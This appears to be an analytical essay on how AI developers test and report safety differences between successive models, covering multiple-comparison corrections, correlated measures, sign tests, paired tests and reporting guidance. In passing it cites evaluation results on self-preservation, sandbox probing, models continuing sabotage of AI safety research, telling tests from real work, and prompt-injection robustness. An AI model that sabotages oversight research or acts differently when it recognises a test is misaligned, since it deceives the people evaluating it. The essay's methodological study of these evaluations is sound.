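For ten other traits, including self-preservation and probing for ways out of a sandbox, Anthropic says Opus 5 was the best of the models it considered because it was "within noise or lower" on all ten. That standard is easy to meet. A model exactly as safe as Opus 4.8 would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly worse on any one trait, so if the ten traits were independent, it would meet the standard about 78% of the time.

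### Twenty improvements from nothing

Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor on 40 independent measures, and the developer tests each difference at the usual 5% level. On average, two differences will be statistically significant by chance, one in each direction. The probability of at least one false improvement is

$$1 - 0.975^{40} \approx 0.64.$$

There is an 87% chance of at least one false difference in either direction. If the developer skips the tests and counts every higher score as an improvement, it will find about 20 improvements, and 26 would not be unusual.

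With 57 independent traits, the chance of at least one false improvement rises to 76%. The largest apparent improvement would typically be about 2.3 standard errors, which alone would give a p-value of about 0.02. A developer that reported only that trait's p-value would seem to have good evidence of progress. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and the usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each difference when many are tested.

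### Three corrections applied to Opus 5

Ten of the comparisons in Anthropic's safeguards tables give margins for both models without a system prompt. The table below lists them by p-value, calculated from those margins using the half-width reading. The last two columns give the thresholds for two of the correction procedures.

| Rank | Measure | Opus 5 | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
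| 1 | Refusals of harmless requests, all topics | Better | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Harmless answers to harmful requests, all topics | Worse | below 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Refusals of harmless requests, child safety | Better | 0.0058 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Harmless answers to risky requests, disordered eating | Worse | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Refusals of harmless requests, disordered eating | Better | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
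| 6 | Refusals of harmless requests, suicide and self-harm | Better | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Long conversations, child safety | Worse | 0.24 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Long conversations, suicide and self-harm | Better | 0.24 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Long conversations, elections | Better | 0.73 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Harmless answers to risky requests, suicide and self-harm | Same | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

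Without any correction, the top five differences are significant.

The Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be no higher than 0.005, and only the top two differences qualify.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the one after that with 0.05/8, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the developer stops and treats that difference and all those with larger p-values as not significant. Here the third p-value, 0.0058, is below its threshold of 0.0063, but the fourth is above its own, so three differences are significant. Holm's procedure never yields fewer significant differences than Bonferroni's, and it offers the same protection against false findings.

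The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold for the p-value at rank *i* to *i* × 0.05/10. The developer finds the lowest row in the table that meets its threshold, which is again rank 3, and counts that row and every row above it as significant. Unlike in Holm's procedure, a failure partway down doesn't end the search. If ranks 4 and 5 both had p-values of 0.024, rank 5 would meet its threshold of 0.025, so rank 4 would also count as significant, even though 0.024 is above its own threshold of 0.020.

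Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. It allows some false findings but detects more real differences, so it suits a developer screening dozens of traits for ones to investigate. Developers who can tolerate more false leads often set the rate at 10%. Doing so here would double each threshold in the last column and make the top five differences significant.

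The fall in harmless answers passes all three corrections, so the number of comparisons can't explain it. The result at rank 3 is more doubtful. Its p-value is so close to Holm's threshold that rounding in the card could change whether it passes, and the usual formula is unreliable for refusal rates this close to zero.

Correction also makes real regressions easier to miss. In the earlier example of a pass rate that falls from 85% to 80%, Bonferroni's correction for 57 measures would cut the chance of detecting the decline from 26% to about 2%. Developers should therefore be more willing to apply the correction to gains they announce than to declines they investigate. A decline that is not significant after correction may still be worth retesting with a larger sample.

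### When the measures overlap

All of these calculations are harder when the measures are related, as they are in the Opus 5 card. The overall test of harmful requests includes disordered eating, which Anthropic says contributed to the fall in that test, so ranks 2 and 4 are partly the same result. In the audit, one conversation in which a model helps with a fraud could worsen its scores for fraud, cooperation with misuse and general misaligned behaviour.

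Correlation doesn't change the average number of false differences, but it makes them occur together. Suppose the 40 measures were four groups of ten, and the measures in each group always moved together. There would still be two false differences on average, but the chance of having any would fall from 87% to 19%, and any that occurred would come in groups of ten. A developer that saw ten measures improve might well take this for a broad gain in safety.

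Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures are valid however the measures are related, but they are stricter than necessary when the measures overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent measures and for common kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version covers other patterns and, with ten tests, divides the thresholds by about 2.9.

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) deal with both overlap and multiple comparisons in *BioDisclose*. They tested whether five AI systems would reveal dangerous biomedical information. They wrote 24 scenarios and presented each in 20 ways, such as an academic text or a historical document, for a total of 480 prompts. The share of answers with detailed technical information ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

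Zhu and colleagues didn't treat the 480 prompts as independent. They calculated confidence intervals with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rates to see how much they vary. To compare two systems, they used a permutation test on the scenarios. If the systems were equally safe, swapping their results on any scenario would make no difference on average, so the p-value is the share of random swaps that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. They then applied Holm's correction because five systems make ten pairs.

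The result depends heavily on whether the prompt or the scenario is the unit of analysis. The closest pair is Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 9.2% and 21.5%. Their gap is more than five standard errors if all 480 prompts are independent, but only about 1.2 if the 20 versions of each scenario always get the same result. Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and a test that uses scenarios as the unit estimates where from the data. Gringras's study of scaffolds, another recent example, corrected for testing three of them, and neither correction required a new experiment.

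### What reaches the summary

A developer can't put 114 comparisons in a summary, so it has to choose which ones to include. If it chooses the largest changes, it will tend to overstate them because of regression to the mean.

One part of the health test HealthBench scores models on criteria that doctors agreed on. In its card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI listed only the criteria whose scores had moved by more than two percentage points since GPT-5.2 Instant. The new model was better at asking for missing information (up 4.4 points) and at hedging when uncertainty was unavoidable (up 4.0). It was worse at gathering context before referring a user elsewhere (down 10.1) and at handling cases where local healthcare conditions might matter (down 5.5).

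This cut-off treats gains and losses alike, which is a strength, and the largest change on the list is a loss. But it isn't a significance test. Whether chance could move a criterion's score by two points depends on how many conversations the criterion applies to, and OpenAI doesn't report that number. The table assumes that answers are independent and that both models have a true pass rate of 95%, which is close to the overall scores on this part of the test.

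| Conversations per model | Chance that an unchanged criterion moves by more than 2 points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 5,000 | below 0.001% |

With 100 conversations, OpenAI would list about half of all unchanged criteria. With 5,000, it would list almost none, but it would also leave out a real and clearly significant change of 1.5 points. The fall of 10.1 points is probably real, since on the same assumptions it would be significant with about 70 conversations. The gains of about four points are less certain.

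The cut-off also makes the reported changes look larger, on average, than they really are. Suppose a criterion truly improves by one point and the standard error of the difference is two points. OpenAI would list it as a gain about 31% of the time, and the reported gain would average 3.3 points.

A developer can also select results before publication by choosing which measurements to include. For Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the alignment chapter against internal discussions for important omissions. Mythos 5 found that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, although early measurements suggested that it could pass on their claims without checking them. It also judged that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. Anthropic revised the chapter and published the review. The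 review was not independent, since Mythos 5 is also an Anthropic model, but Mythos 5 could see measurements that outside readers could not have known were missing.

Anthropic is more candid about declines in the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. It says the new model's rate of harmless answers was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, whereas the previous summary mentioned only high rates. It also says the model got worse in long conversations about surveillance and in those about influence operations.

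But the different treatment of gains and losses continues. In a single sentence, Anthropic says that results on election integrity were slightly lower "but within the margin of error", and that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. It doesn't say whether the gain was also within the margin. The overall verdict is still "broadly comparable". The rate of harmless answers has now fallen in two successive releases, and both times the overall results were described as comparable. If each card compares a model only with its predecessor, small declines can add up to a large one unnoticed.

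Public accounts focus on the overall result. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model achieved the best scores to date on the behavioural audit. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Neither account includes the number of differences that are larger than chance would produce.

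### When every score points the same way

A developer could argue, with good reason, that nobody needs to test each difference when nearly all of them point in the same direction. Small differences that are individually insignificant can together be strong evidence, which would not show up if each one were tested and corrected separately.

The simplest way to measure this evidence is a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, not its size. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of OpenAI's categories for users under 18. If the models were equally safe and the categories independent, Astra would have a 1 in 2 chance of leading in each category and a $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64, chance of leading in all six. The chance that either model would lead in all six is 1 in 32, which is still below 5%.

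But the categories probably aren't independent. If one grader marks all six and slightly prefers the way Astra words its refusals, all six of Astra's scores will rise. If the categories share templates, a template that Sol happens to handle badly will lower several of its scores. Training also affects every category at once, so a single change that made Astra more cautious with teenagers could raise all six scores. The six higher scores would then reflect one real improvement.

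A lead in every one of a set of correlated measures is some evidence of a real difference, but much less than it appears to be. If chance variation in the six differences follows a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the probability that Astra leads in all six by luck rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 7. With 40 such measures, it would be 1 in 41, compared with about one in a trillion if they were independent.

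The choice of group also matters. A card with ten separate groups of six categories would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one group in which the new model did better in all six, even if all the categories were independent. A sign test is most convincing if the developer chose the group before seeing the results.

The Opus 5 card contains a longer sweep. Anthropic gives 24 scores for resistance to prompt injection in its tables on coding, computer use and browsing, and Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all of them. For 24 independent measures, the probability would be about 1 in 17 million. But these are three tests with eight scores each. Anthropic reports each test with and without extended thinking, with and without extra safeguards, and by attempts as well as by scenarios. Three out of three has a probability of 1 in 8. The size of the gains is much better evidence than their direction,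 as in the fall from 81 vulnerable browser scenarios to 11. (On coding, the attacker had trained on earlier models, so the gain may be inflated in the same way as Astra's on OpenAI's jailbreak set.)

Consistency across scores can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the overall result. In the safeguards tables, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on 16 scores and worse on eight, with six ties. Even if the 24 untied scores were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven fairly often (p = 0.15). The scores for single requests look different when separated by type.

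| Type of request | Opus 5 better | Opus 5 worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests (fewer refusals is better) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful or risky requests (more harmless answers is better) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Opus 5 was more willing to answer both kinds of request. That is an improvement for users with harmless questions but a small regression for safety, and adding up the 20 scores would mix the two. These scores overlap too, but the two largest changes, at the top of the list of ten p-values, fit the same pattern.

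Agreement between tests is more informative when the tests have less in common. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 with its own scenarios, in which a model takes over work that is already sabotaging AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, about 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8. If UK AISI took the same number of samples from Opus 4.8, 0.8% would be about 12 cases. The difference between the models would then be significant (p = 0.01), assuming the samples were independent.

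The institute's scenarios were not part of Anthropic's audit, so this result supports the audit's conclusion better than another trait scored by Mythos 5 would. A model may still recognise both as tests, so they share one possible source of error. When the institute asked the models to tell real work from imitations of it, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Opus 4.8 86%.

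## Whether developers should be expected to test such differences

Developers already test some differences between models for statistical significance, though OpenAI has often tested only the declines. Whether outsiders should expect the same for improvements depends on what a test would add and what resources it would take.

### The case for testing

Miller proposes error bars on the premise that evaluations are experiments and that researchers should analyse them as other sciences do. Anthropic adds that a score has meaning only in relation to other scores. On this view, "safer than its predecessor" reports the result of a two-arm experiment, and readers should get the analysis such an experiment needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites clinical medicine as a field that benefited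 from reporting standards.

The developer usually has the data already. If it ran both models on the same prompts, it can count the discordant prompts, which is all the data required for McNemar's test. Anthropic calls the extra precision from pairing "free". OpenAI ran the test on eight categories for GPT-5.5 Instant, so it can be done as part of preparing a system card. The calculation takes very little work compared with running two models on thousands of prompts and grading the answers.

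Testing the difference costs more if the developer copied the predecessor's score from an old model card and must rerun that model, but a fair comparison requires the rerun anyway. A test large enough to detect a small gain can also be expensive. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 85% to 88% takes about 2,000 independent prompts per model, which is cheap for single questions but not for long agent tasks.

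Few researchers run statistical tests even in academic work. Arawjo cites a figure in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any such test.

### The objections

A developer could argue that many gaps are too large to need a test, and this is right for gaps like the rise in the refusal rate on high-risk biology attacks from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which was clearly not due to chance. But readers also need to know the number of prompts, because the size of a gap is a poor guide by itself. In the Opus 5 card, a rise of eight points on conversations about suicide and self-harm could easily be due to chance, while a fall of about one point on harmful requests almost certainly isn't.

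Another objection, which also has no single named proponent, is that a p-value for a safety test refers to no clear population. The usual formulas treat prompts as a random sample, and even Anthropic asks readers to "imagine" the universe from which the questions came. But red-teamers write the attacks they can think of and keep the ones that work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a good reply. Its *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a publication on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

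Suppose an old model fails 12 of 200 attacks and a new one fails six, including two that both models fail. Suppose also that each model always responds the same way to the same attack. The new model is then certainly better on these 200 attacks, by three percentage points. But the result is weak evidence about similar attacks, because the old model alone failed ten and the new model alone failed four (p = 0.18). A developer that doesn't treat its attacks as representative of others can skip the p-value, but it can then claim only that the new model did better on those 200, not that it is "more robust to jailbreaks", which is a claim about other attacks too.

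A third argument is that error bars measure sampling error, which is a smaller problem than systematic error. Even Arawjo, who wants more error bars, says that benchmarks are almost always noisy estimates of performance because they don't measure quite what they are meant to. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct choice. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. Error bars on OpenAI's two equal scores would not have shown that o3 was better than o1 at a potentially dangerous skill.

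Sampling error can still be large. In *Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly ask* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a contributor describes a study of variance in machine-learning benchmarks, which found that sampling noise in the test set was the dominant factor. But the study concerned random variation, so it doesn't show that sampling error is larger than biases such as a badly chosen format.

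The stronger reply is that both chance and bias can distort a comparison. There is little point in arguing about the grader if chance alone could explain the gap. Otherwise, the confidence interval shows how much bias it would take to explain the gap away. On the more likely reading of Anthropic's margins, the interval for Opus 4.1's gain over Opus 4 runs from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The gain would remain significant unless the grading or the choice of prompts had favoured the newer model by about a point.

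Arawjo also warns about yes-or-no reading, citing research on a "cliff effect" in which people treat a value as either inside an error bar or outside it. He is writing about charts, but readers can make the same mistake with a threshold of p = 0.05. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, five failures against none would count as "comparable" and six against none as a significant decline. For charts, Arawjo suggests bars that fade beyond the 95% interval. In a table, a developer can print the interval and the exact p-value instead of an asterisk. A developer who leaves the numbers out and writes "markedly improved" is still making a yes-or-no judgment, and readers can't check it.

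These objections are good reasons not to require p < 0.05 before a developer announces an improvement, but they do not justify withholding the numbers a reader needs to calculate the uncertainty.

### Other ways to show the uncertainty

The simplest alternative is an interval for the difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the old model failed 30 and the new one 20, with 15 failures in common. If *b* is the number of prompts that only the old model failed and *c* the number that only the new one failed, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly

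$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With *b* = 15 and *c* = 5, the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The p-value of 0.04 indicates that the gain is probably not due to chance, but the interval also shows that it could be trivial.

A Bayesian analysis, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, can give the probability that the new model is safer. The analyst starts with a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible answers before seeing the data. If the prior treats every possible split of the discordant prompts as equally likely, a result of 15 to 5 gives a 98.7% probability that the new model is safer on prompts of this kind. A sceptic who expects successive models to be similar might start as if an earlier test had split 18 discordant prompts nine to nine, which lowers the probability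 to about 95%. Outsiders can try their own priors if the developer publishes the counts, but not if it publishes only the final probability.

NIST recommends considering a hierarchical method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how difficult each question is as well as how well each model performs. A simple version for a safety test is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - b_i,$$

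where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model *m* passes prompt *i*, $a_m$ is the model's general resistance and $b_i$ is the prompt's difficulty. The improvement is the new model's $a$ minus the old one's. An extra term can account for prompts that share a template.

NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often gave more precise estimates than current techniques. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one task than the other.

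This method requires more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a prompt that is hard for one model is just as hard for the other. Attacks written to beat older models probably violate that assumption, as may have happened in the Astra jailbreak test. An outsider would need the results for each prompt to check whether it holds.

A developer can also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. In the example, the interval starts at 0.1, so a developer that had set half a point as the smallest gain worth announcing would not have shown a gain that large. Outsiders can check that the developer kept to its threshold only if it published the threshold before the test. STREAM has a related criterion, on whether a report gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions and says whether the developer registered them in advance. Reed and colleagues found no concrete conditions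 of this kind in spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Outsiders could check the most if developers released a file with each model's result on every prompt. The file would need only a code for each prompt, a code for its template, and each model's passes and failures. It could omit the prompts themselves, so attackers wouldn't get a list of jailbreaks and future models couldn't train on the test.

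| What the developer publishes | What an outsider could check | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the difference | Whether the gain could be zero or trivial | The calculation, unless the counts are there too |
| Bayesian or hierarchical estimate | Whether the stated assumptions are plausible | How well the model fits the data |
| Smallest difference that matters, recorded before the test | Whether the developer changed its standard afterwards | The results themselves |
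| Coded results for every prompt | Pairing, clusters, intervals and other priors | The grading and the quality of the prompts |

Even publishing the results for every prompt wouldn't reveal a biased grader. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

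### Official and expert guidance

Existing guidance is mostly about measuring what a model can do, not whether it behaves more safely than its predecessor. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest to binding. NIST has published the report on statistical models. In January 2026 it also published a draft on benchmark testing, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, produced its *Best Practice* (2026).

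| Guidance | Binding? | What it includes on uncertainty | Comparisons or single scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law | Significance, power and repeated runs, as examples of good practice | Both, including comparison with a "safe reference model" |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Both |
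| NIST AI 800-3 (statistical models) | No | Methods for estimating both kinds of accuracy | Both, on capability benchmarks |
| STREAM | No | Number of questions, number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | Mainly single scores |
| International Network | No | Enough questions to detect a difference | Both, but not for refusal tests |

The chapter of the EU Code applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories commit to "high scientific and technical rigour" in evaluating systemic risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Code lists measuring statistical significance and power only as examples of how they may show this rigour. The commitment covers tests of capability and of safeguards against jailbreaks, but it wouldn't obviously cover an ordinary claim that a model is less sycophantic.

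The Code also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be its own earlier model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores are safer because the benchmarks measure potentially dangerous abilities. A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk.

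Suppose the new model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and the reference model answers 50. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 9-point drop to a 19-point gain. A developer could call the scores equal only within a margin of error of about 14 points, which is not negligible. The developer must also allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Together, these conditions resemble a non-inferiority test, which is harder to pass with a small sample. The Code gives no number for either margin.

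The public may not see the evidence. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. They publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

NIST describes the practices in its January draft as preliminary and voluntary. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The International Network also drew on the draft for its principle that tests should allow meaningful comparison across models, versions or points in time.

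The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare, and recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A developer that followed this advice would avoid several of the problems in the earlier cases. But the network's guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't apply to most claims that a model is safer.

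UK AISI's most practical contribution to the statistics is Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Anthropic notes that Inspect correctly computes standard errors when a model answers each question several times. Using Inspect is voluntary, however, and a standard error for each model's score does not by itself test the difference between two models.

STREAM is more specific about what developers should report, but its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and excludes red-teaming. In model reports published before STREAM, Reed and colleagues found labelled confidence intervals for the virology test in the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not in those on o3 or Opus 4, although all three developers had used some version of the test.

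### The shortest table that would make a claim checkable

A developer could let others check a claim of improvement by reporting eight items, none of which reveals a prompt. The table shows these items for the example of 1,000 prompts, with some invented details.

| Entry | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | To calculate rates and intervals |
| Answers per prompt, for each model | 1 | To tell failed answers from failed prompts |
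| Failures, old model | 30 | To see the starting rate |
| Failures, new model | 20 | To see the absolute and relative change |
| Prompts only the old model failed | 15 | To run a paired test |
| Prompts only the new model failed | 5 | To run a paired test |
| How the developer chose the prompts | Written before testing either model, with no shared templates | To look for selection and clusters |
| Number of measures compared | 12 | To correct for multiple comparisons |

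The last entry changes the conclusion because a p-value of 0.04 looks significant alone, but with 12 measures the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.004. Readers can also quickly check the counts for errors, since the difference between the two failure totals must equal the difference between the two discordant counts. If each model answers every prompt several times, the developer can instead count the prompts on which the old model failed more often and those on which the new model did.

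OpenAI came close to this standard in its Codex comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main omission was the two discordant counts.
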